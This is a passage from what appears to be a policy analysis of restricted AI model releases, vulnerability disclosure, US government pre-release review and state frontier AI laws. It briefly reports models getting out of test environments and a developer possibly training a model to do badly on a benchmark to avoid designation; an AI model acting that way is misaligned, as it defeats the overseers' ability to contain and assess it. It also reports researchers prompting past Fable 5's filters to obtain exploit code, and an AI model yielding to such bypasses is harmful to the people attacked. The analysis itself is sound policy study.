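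Organisations also have to install the patches, and a two-month preview does little for a company that updates its servers twice a year. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, told organisations to get ready for a wave of patches that will address decades of technical debt, meaning old shortcuts in code that nobody went back to fix.

Extending a preview is therefore an inefficient way to get more repairs when a shortage of people is what limits them. Paying maintainers and reviewers would raise the repair rate r directly. Anthropic did some of this by donating $4 million to open-source security organisations, but it set aside up to $100 million for running the model.

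### How much the model itself contributed

The surge in discoveries doesn't prove that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, separated finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means writing code that uses the flaw to do damage. The evidence was strong for exploitation. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 16 days after Glasswing began, was two or three months ahead of the trend. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

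The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a lot of money and attention to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large codebase.

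Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that the new model did better. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good. The result also suggests that repeated scanning can leave little for a stronger model to find, which is encouraging for defenders. But Mozilla had already searched Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview still found hundreds of flaws. Most software has had much less scrutiny than curl or Firefox.

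Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in discovery is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, made a similar point in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), adding that the model scans large amounts of code much faster. Fewer false alarms are valuable when human checking is the bottleneck. But if Epoch AI is right, the restriction protected people mainly by keeping attackers from using a model that is good at writing exploits, and defenders could have done most of their search with public models on the same budget.

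### Fable 5 goes on general sale

On June 9, 63 days after the announcement of Glasswing, Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was for a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's system sent Fable 5 users' questions about cybersecurity or biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). For a flaw reported on April 7, maintainers still had 27 of their 90 days left. But the public had not received the hacking ability, so defenders' head start with it had not ended.

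A week earlier, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards good enough for the general release of a model with Mythos-level hacking ability. Such safeguards are hard to make both strong and precise because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. For Fable 5, Anthropic gave up much of the precision by setting its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In the month before launch, it had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. The delay also gave Anthropic time to build these filters, which may have done more to protect the public than the first few dozen open-source patches.

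Almost at once, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its filters. They used it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from both new models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off every customer. The company objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

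Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. It still trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also blocks ordinary programming requests more often than before. The government lifted its order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had an interest in calling the bypass minor, but its comparison with weaker models is a reasonable test, and outsiders with access to those models could repeat it.

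OpenAI has since taken a similar approach. After a government request to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, the company said in September that it would release Astra broadly but at first limit the model's most powerful hacking capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This kind of release lets most users have the rest of the model without waiting.

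### Who has to wait

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS, described Glasswing as limiting the model to "a few major technology companies". This slightly understated the first group, which also included 40 smaller organisations, but few members came from power, water, healthcare or communications. On June 2 Anthropic announced about 150 more members, in over 15 countries, partly to fill those gaps. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's roughly 200 members would be about one in a thousand of that group even if it numbered only 200,000.

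Missing out on early access matters less for organizations that use shared software, because the vendor can fix it for everyone. A dentist's office benefits when Microsoft patches Windows, without using the model itself. Early access matters more for programs that a company wrote for itself and for old equipment whose maker no longer issues updates. Open-source maintainers are somewhere in between. They could apply for access, and Anthropic scanned many of their projects anyway, but some then received reports faster than they could handle them.

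A country that relies on a preview run from the United States can also lose access suddenly, for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. After the June order, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on June 26, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for the other partners at home and abroad.

Small firms could buy Fable 5 but could not use it to secure their systems. In October, Anthropic opened a scheme with three levels of access for qualifying security professionals, which helps firms that employ one.

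In late August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes the signers calling this time "the defenders' window". Some of them sell security products and gain from the alarm. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) mentions hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets, but small ones are among the least likely to have staff who could use early access to a model.

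### Weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had told the US government and were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They wrote that "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act."

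Anthropic publishes such work when it puts nobody at risk. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES, neither of which affected any system in use. The December findings affect some deployed systems, and no patch will fix them because the weaknesses are in the mathematics. Users have to replace the algorithm wherever it occurs.

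Replacements already exist. NIST, the American standards agency, has issued standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. The companies say the new weaknesses don't affect those standards. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), had argued in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already switching to new ones.

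Switching to post-quantum cryptography takes much longer than patching. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, though they had previously planned to take several years. The US National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). In Britain, the deadline for the highest-priority work is still January 1, 2031, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*. A later switch cannot protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

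In a joint statement on December 2, the NSA and two other US agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". That assessment holds only while nobody else can make and use the discovery. Two companies made such discoveries separately within months, which suggests that a third could, and both note that labs outside the US also do research. The discovery has to stay secret until 2031, which seems unlikely.

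It is also hard to keep an attack secret while telling people how to protect themselves from it. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes an inference by Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-regarded cryptography library. From the algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged, he inferred that the undisclosed discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. If he is right, attackers could have drawn the same conclusion. This problem is smaller in ordinary coordinated disclosure, because at first only the maintainer has to know.

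Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, objects that NIST has named no affected algorithms and that the experts who know are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. He worries that frightened organisations will rush the change, at high cost, and knock important systems offline. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, also calls the disclosure messy and says dire speculation filled the information gap. Allies with intelligence ties learned more than the public. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the technology chief of Britain's cyber agency told reporters the discovery was new and valid, but that he had learned of it through classified channels.

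Withholding the method is easy to defend, since publishing it would help attackers immediately, while users of the affected algorithms need months or years to replace them. The case for withholding the algorithms' names is weaker, because administrators can't replace everything at once and without the names have to guess what to replace first.

### Would this work for biology?

Biology is a much harder case, because finding a danger there doesn't usually reveal an easy fix. Finding a software flaw shows which code needs changing, and once someone has written a patch, copying it to a million machines takes almost no effort. If a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, running the model for longer would not make anyone immune. A vaccine has to go through trials, manufacturing and distribution to clinics. Biology also has no equivalent of a software maintainer to whom a researcher could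 privately report the problem.

Toner, who stresses that she is not a biosecurity expert, suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing antivirals and vaccines that work against many pathogens. Drug and vaccine researchers might benefit from early access to a model. But screening and stockpiles mainly need money and rules, and a government can start on them before any particular model exists. These measures take years, so a delay like Glasswing's 63 days makes almost no difference to them.

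Early warning could still make a real difference. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. Governments that acted on that warning would have gained far more time than any company has offered by holding back a model. In biology, a release delay is useful mostly for building and testing filters like those on Fable 5, which protect the public only until someone releases an equally capable model without them.

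## Government review before release in the United States

The Trump administration had mostly removed rules on AI until Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It then began asking to see the models that are best at hacking before other people could use them. Since then, it has issued an executive order, asked OpenAI to limit a launch, written a framework that it won't publish and signed an accord with six companies. Only the request to OpenAI is known to have delayed a release, by 13 days.

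### How the executive order works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. An executive order directs federal agencies and does not by itself bind private companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

Much of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) concerns the defence of computer systems. The order gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening federal networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. Project Glasswing mostly missed these kinds of organisation. The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which patches are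 most urgent. A clearinghouse could do more good than a longer preview, because flaws took much longer to fix than to find during Glasswing. But the order announced no new money for repairs, and only called for a check on whether existing grant programmes could pay for AI that detects flaws.

The part about releasing models is short. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the following procedure:

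1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of advanced hacking ability and choose a threshold on it.
2. A developer asks the government whether a model crosses the threshold. It can ask while the model is still in development.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".
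4. The developer gives the government access to the covered model for up to 30 days, under agreed rules on confidentiality and use.
5. The developer and the government together choose trusted partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The order also has no procedure for a bad result, and it gives officials no power to extend the review, block the release or require a fix if they find something alarming on day 29.

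Because the benchmark is classified, a company can't tell on its own whether its model is covered. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* therefore advises developers of models with significant hacking ability to expect that they will need to ask the government. Although the arrangement is formally voluntary, this gives cautious companies a strong reason to contact the government early.

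### What the 30 days come before

The order asks developers to give the government access "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners", where "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. The government's 30 days come before the trusted-partner preview, not directly before general release. The order sets no length for the preview and no waiting period for the public.

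Many accounts blur the sequence of access set out in the executive order. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes the government getting access before companies release models to the public. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) refers to 30 days of "pre-release" access for the government and some infrastructure operators, as if both got the same 30 days. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, mentions only access before release. Latham & Watkins, whose clients have to follow the procedure, gives the sequence as it appears in the order.

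The government's head start over the public can be much longer than 30 days. Glasswing's partners got Mythos Preview on April 7, and the public got its successor, Fable 5, on June 9. If the order had applied, officials could have had Mythos Preview from March 8, 30 days before the partners got it and 93 days before the public got Fable 5.

If a company plans no preview, the text gives no date from which to count back. Officials might then treat the public as the next recipient and count back from the public release, in which case the common reading would be right in practice.

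The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government a single day would comply with the order. A full 30 days includes about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice gives as an example. It is more than twice the one to two weeks that METR needs at minimum for a standard evaluation.

### The draft Trump withdrew in May

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several prominent technology executives objected. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) quotes his explanation: "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it."

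Politico published a leaked draft of the executive order on May 22. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to the draft, and *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies only two notable differences. The signed order added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult, and it cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

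The table below compares the three lengths, using METR's doubling time of 3.6 months and the average gap of 25 days between the main releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 2026. The last column assumes the NSA would designate all of those models.

| Access | Working days | Growth in the frontier's time horizon meanwhile | Models under review at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (some in industry) | 10 | 9% | 0.6 |
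| 30 days (signed order) | 21 | 21% | 1.2 |
| 90 days (May draft) | 64 | 77% | 3.6 |

Thirty days is a sensible compromise for testing alone. Fourteen days would leave no slack when a test breaks, and a report that took 90 days would describe a model well behind the developer's latest. But 30 days leaves less time for repairs. Under the May draft's window, maintainers could have had the full 90 days of the disclosure convention to fix a flaw that officials found on the first day, before any private partner had the model. The shorter window moves most of that work into the preview or later.

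### The 13-day limit on GPT-5.6

Officials first held back a model before the framework existed. On Wednesday, June 24, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go to a short list of trusted partners before anyone else. Stan calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of conversations with two White House offices, one led by the National Cyber Director and the other responsible for science and technology policy. Under the order, the director of the NSA, which is separate from both offices, decides which models are covered.

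OpenAI began the limited preview on June 26. In its announcement, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. Altman wrote publicly that the preview was "instead of the open access launch we were planning on", so the government caused the entire wait.

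OpenAI and Altman described the government's role differently. The company wrote of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which suggests that it was only informing the government. Altman had told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". By his account, officials could veto individual customers, which OpenAI's public wording does not mention.

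On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone the next day, 13 days after the preview began and 15 days after Altman told his staff.

It is clear when officials approved GPT-5.6, but not why. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, gives a detailed account of the episode that mentions no tests by officials during the 13-day delay, no findings and no conditions on their approval. In early August, five Democratic senators were still asking the White House what standards it used to evaluate models. The NSA or another agency may have tested GPT-5.6 thoroughly and found it acceptable, OpenAI may have strengthened a safeguard, or officials may simply have given way to a company that wanted to sell its product. Each explanation would support a different judgment of the delay, and outsiders have no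 good way to tell which is right.

The 13-day delay was too short for much defensive work. According to Anthropic, a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, so one that a partner found with GPT-5.6 on the first day would typically have been patched the day after the public release. But thirteen days is enough for a standard evaluation by a team that is ready to start, and the team may have started earlier because OpenAI had already shown officials what the model could do.

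The request also went further than the order Trump had signed three weeks earlier. The order describes a voluntary government review before a preview that the developer already plans. In this case the developer had planned no preview, and officials asked for one, helped choose the participants and decided when it could end. On July 2, while the preview was still running, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the government was negotiating with companies over standards for releasing models, so officials were applying a restriction while still discussing its rules.

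### The August framework

The White House says it met the order's August 1 deadline for the voluntary framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 3 that officials would not disclose what was in the document, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to review the framework. The fullest account of the meeting is *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Officials confirmed that they would share the framework's details only with the companies attending. Participants discussed whether they needed another meeting to settle those details, so it was unclear whether the framework was as final as the White House had announced. The National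 Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary were leading the work together, with no single department or official in charge.

Two people at the meeting said that Trump's advisers had told companies the voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models for now. This exception is strange if the tests are meant to catch dangerous models in time, since nobody can recall published weights. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia favour open weights and argue that they increase competition and help defenders. A voluntary American scheme would also have little influence over Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. These arguments are weaker against a 30-day review of an American open model than against restricting open models in general. The review would delay release by a month at most, and it is the last chance to find a problem while someone can still fix it.

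On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had yet to release the framework. On October 13, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that outsiders still could not answer, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework was apparently still unpublished in early December.

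The answer to Conner's question about foreign governments affects how much testing gets done. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluated Mythos Preview's hacking ability and published the result. If the framework keeps a covered model from allied testers during the American review, some of the time it gives American officials is taken from British testers, who have been more willing to tell the public what they found.

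### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that Trump wants the government to use for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it calls for four layers of control:

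- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering hacking, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from breaking into systems unintentionally
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them

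The accord covers more than the order does, including biology and chemistry, and its controls begin during training. The signatories added the promise about break-ins after several incidents in which models got out of test environments, including the one at OpenAI in July. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, although its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

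The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the signatories met the administration's AI task force. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. They will also announce by that date how they intend to introduce the internal controls. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

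These dates are an improvement, but they are deadlines for hiring people and holding meetings. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Under the published commitments, a company can release a model before an auditor has looked at its controls. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after signing the accord and six weeks before its deadline to have an auditor. The accord does not give anyone time to assess a particular model, though it could improve safety over a year or two if auditors get real access and boards act on what they report.

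### Licensing without a law

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps together amount to a de facto licensing system, though it concedes that no single step does. The order promised not to require permission. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which forced the company to cut off its customers. Two weeks after that, OpenAI agreed to a request to limit GPT-5.6, and it launched the model widely only after officials approved. A company that has just seen a rival lose its main product is not choosing freely when it agrees to a request from the same government. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly says that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

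One reply is that the government needs a way to act quickly when a model is dangerous, and that Congress has not provided one. The think tank accepts much of this. It grants that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar, but it objects to the lack of limits. It wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic also supports mandatory testing and a government power to block high-risk models, even though it lost its products in June.

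An informal request is also hard to challenge in court. By its own terms, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, and a company that agrees to wait has no formal decision to appeal. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks the most important legal questions in AI now concern the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. If creating and distributing a model is protected expression, making a developer wait for approval starts to resemble censorship before publication. Ball also asks who outside the companies would have standing to sue. This matters because the companies depend on the government's goodwill and may prefer a two-week wait to two years in court.

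The objection is persuasive about June and July. Whether it applies to the present system depends on the framework, which might set proper limits and deadlines or just make the June arrangement permanent.

### Room for favouritism

A government that decides who gets a model early can favor its allies. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples. Officials could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not its Democratic counterpart, or they could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family has invested go ahead. The administration is already in a dispute with Anthropic. Since February, the Defense Department has been fighting in court to designate the company a "supply chain risk".

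The order's one safeguard against favouritism is that a benchmark score and an NSA decision determine whether a model is covered. A fixed threshold leaves less room for favours than a judgement by political staff. But the NSA director consults White House officials before deciding, and outsiders cannot check the score. The order also has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, which is where an official could help a friend most.

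The restrictions in June hurt Anthropic more than OpenAI, but this does not prove favouritism. Anthropic's models were restricted for 18 days when they were already on sale, while OpenAI's were restricted for 13 days before release. Amazon's researchers had just found a way past Fable 5's filters, and no such finding about GPT-5.6 had become public, so an impartial official might have made the same decisions as a biased one. Published criteria would let outsiders tell whether officials were biased, and would protect honest officials from the accusation.

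The secrecy of the review framework puts smaller developers at a disadvantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework. A startup planning a model can't budget for a review whose length, cost and threshold it doesn't know, while OpenAI and Google can at least ask someone who attended the preview.

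### Too few testers, and tests of hacking alone

Thirty days of access is useful only if the government has people to test the model. The order directs one agency to hire more cybersecurity specialists, but everything in it depends on existing funds. Based on the table above, reviewing every main model from three companies for 30 days would mean having one or two under review at all times. The NSA could manage this with a dedicated team, but it would be much harder if all the companies at the August meeting submitted models, or if the same specialists also had to confirm flaws for the clearinghouse.

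The quality of the tests matters as much as the number of people. The security expert Alex Stamos argued against the June export controls in Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* and called the available security evaluations "not fantastic". He thinks Mythos is probably the best model for finding bugs, but says its lead is large on some tests and small on others. A threshold on one of these tests could separate two models that are almost equally dangerous. The NSA's classified benchmark may be better than the public ones because the agency can compare a model with its own hackers.

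Private testers could do some of the review work. Google has proposed an independent body, funded by industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits. The accord will also place outside auditors in six companies, which will pay for them. But all six need to hire by the same date, and METR, for one, is already short of capacity, so at first the companies may mostly compete for people already doing this work.

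The benchmark measures only hacking. The order would not cover a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen unless it was also good at breaking into computers, although the Center for American Progress describes covered frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models. The order also includes no test for whether a model deceives its users or resists control.

Starting with hacking was defensible because Mythos Preview had just drawn attention to that danger, and a few weeks' warning is much more useful against hacking than against biological threats. The models best at hacking are also likely to be among the most capable overall, so the threshold may cover most of the models that raise concerns about biology. But those models may not be tested for biological risks. The order mentions "use" requirements, which would allow the access agreement to limit officials to the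 purpose of the review. If it does, biologists elsewhere in government might have no permission to examine a model that the NSA has had for a month.

### Secrecy

The administration keeps secret the benchmark and its threshold, the results, the list of trusted partners and the framework itself. The case for secrecy is much stronger for some of these than for others.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense. A developer that knew them could train its model to do well, or to do badly if it wanted to avoid designation. The questions might also reveal which kinds of attack the NSA considers most promising. Detailed results could show criminals which abilities to look for, and developers would hesitate to hand over an unreleased model if their trade secrets might leak. The order therefore provides for nondisclosure agreements and has officials share their assessments with developers "as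 appropriate".

None of this justifies keeping the procedure's rules secret. An attacker gains nothing from learning how long a review lasts, who can extend it, how a company can contest a designation or whether open-weight models are exempt. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework. The five senators also wanted clear and transparent rules instead of instructions that keep changing, and asked the administration to work with Congress on a public system.

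Secrecy also determines who benefits from a delay. During the 13 days of the GPT-5.6 preview, officials could study the model, partners could use it, and OpenAI could prepare its launch. Everyone else learned nothing that would help them judge whether the model was safe, whether the government had examined it carefully or whether to prepare for it. A longer review would have left them no better informed if it were equally secret. A secret review might even leave them worse off if they take official approval as evidence of safety when officials only briefly examined one kind of risk.

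The government could fix most of this without revealing its test questions. For each review, it could publish the model's name, the dates access began and ended, the agencies that took part, the subjects they tested, and whether the developer changed anything as a result. Legislators could then see whether reviews lead to changes, and rival companies could see whether officials treat them alike. OpenAI announced the restriction on GPT-5.6 the day it began, so officials can hardly argue that the existence of a review has to stay secret.

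## How long laws and public debate take compared with a delay

Even if officials published every review, legislators would need time to act on what they learned. The table shows how long four laws on frontier models took from first filing to taking effect. The last column gives the number of main models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would release in that time at their 2026 pace of one every 25 days.

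| Law | First filed | Signed | Takes effect | Days | Frontier releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Apr 21, 2021 | June 2024 | Aug 2, 2025 | 1,564 | 63 |
| California SB 53 | Jan 7, 2025 | Sep 29, 2025 | Jan 1, 2026 | 359 | 14 |
| New York RAISE Act | Mar 5, 2025 | Dec 19, 2025 | Jan 1, 2027 | 667 | 27 |
| Illinois SB 315 | May 11, 2026 | Jul 6, 2026 | Jan 1, 2027 | 235 | 9 |

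The state dates come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), Pozza, Scott and White (2026), LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). The fastest of the four took almost four times as long as the 63 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

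California's figure understates how long the state took to legislate. As filed in January 2025, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) only declared an intent to write safeguards. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had spent 2024 on a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. Counting from SB 1047, California took nearly two years to pass a law.

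Illinois could similarly pass its AI law in weeks because other states had already argued over the wording. SB 315 began in 2025 as a technical change to a law on loans, and in May 2026 a senator replaced its text with rules for AI. Both chambers passed it within 18 days. But another Illinois bill with almost the same name dates from February, according to LegiPlex's *Illinois Senate Bill SB3312* (2026). Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that the final law builds on those of California and New York.

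Much of each total is time legislators gave companies to prepare. California allowed 94 days between signing the law and its taking effect, Illinois 179 and New York 378. A legislature could shorten this period in an emergency. Illinois gave companies even longer to meet its most demanding rules. They don't have to publish a safety framework or hire an outside auditor until January 2028.

The EU took longest partly because the technology changed while it was legislating. The European Commission proposed the Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to rework it in 2023 to cover models of that kind. The rules for these models applied from August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them were due to start only a year later, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

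A law's exact requirements can also remain unclear for years after it passes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the example of a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of an incident critical enough to report.

### What governments managed in days and weeks

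A government can act within days if it already has the power. The Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 three days after Anthropic released it. A president can sign an order, or an agency can make agreements with companies, within weeks. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 56 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, reports that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. CAISI already had such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

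The executive order and the Illinois vote both came during the 63 days when the public had no access to a model of this class. This is a better result than the 2023 pause letter might have suggested, but the delay was only partly responsible. CSIS attributes the administration's increased concern about safety to the restricted release of Mythos, and the first Illinois bill predated Mythos Preview. When the delay ended, the order's review procedure was still two months away and the Illinois law was nearly seven months away.

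The delay let governments start responding before criminals could use the same capability. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April, officials would have had the same, perhaps more urgent, reason to act, but attackers would have had the model too.

### Disclosure without a waiting period

None of the three state laws makes a company wait before releasing a model. California's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all require a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model, so a company can publish the report and release the model to customers at the same time. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results,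 and how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

The laws may still give the public some time to read about a model if the company starts with a trusted-partner preview. They define deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, except for development or evaluation. Partners who use a model to secure their own software seem to fit that definition. If so, the company's report is due when the preview begins. California's law was already in force in April, so the report on Mythos Preview would have been due 63 days before anyone could buy Fable 5, although Fable 5 needed its own report.

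Large developers must send a state office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. The public doesn't get this information, and the laws exempt the summaries from public records requests. At OpenAI's recent pace, a company could start using a model internally and put it on sale before its next summary is due.

Earlier versions of these laws were stricter. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She and the legislature then aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's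 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended Act has no such ban. California legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. CSIS finds that, across the states, strict bills failed and bills close to what companies already did became law.

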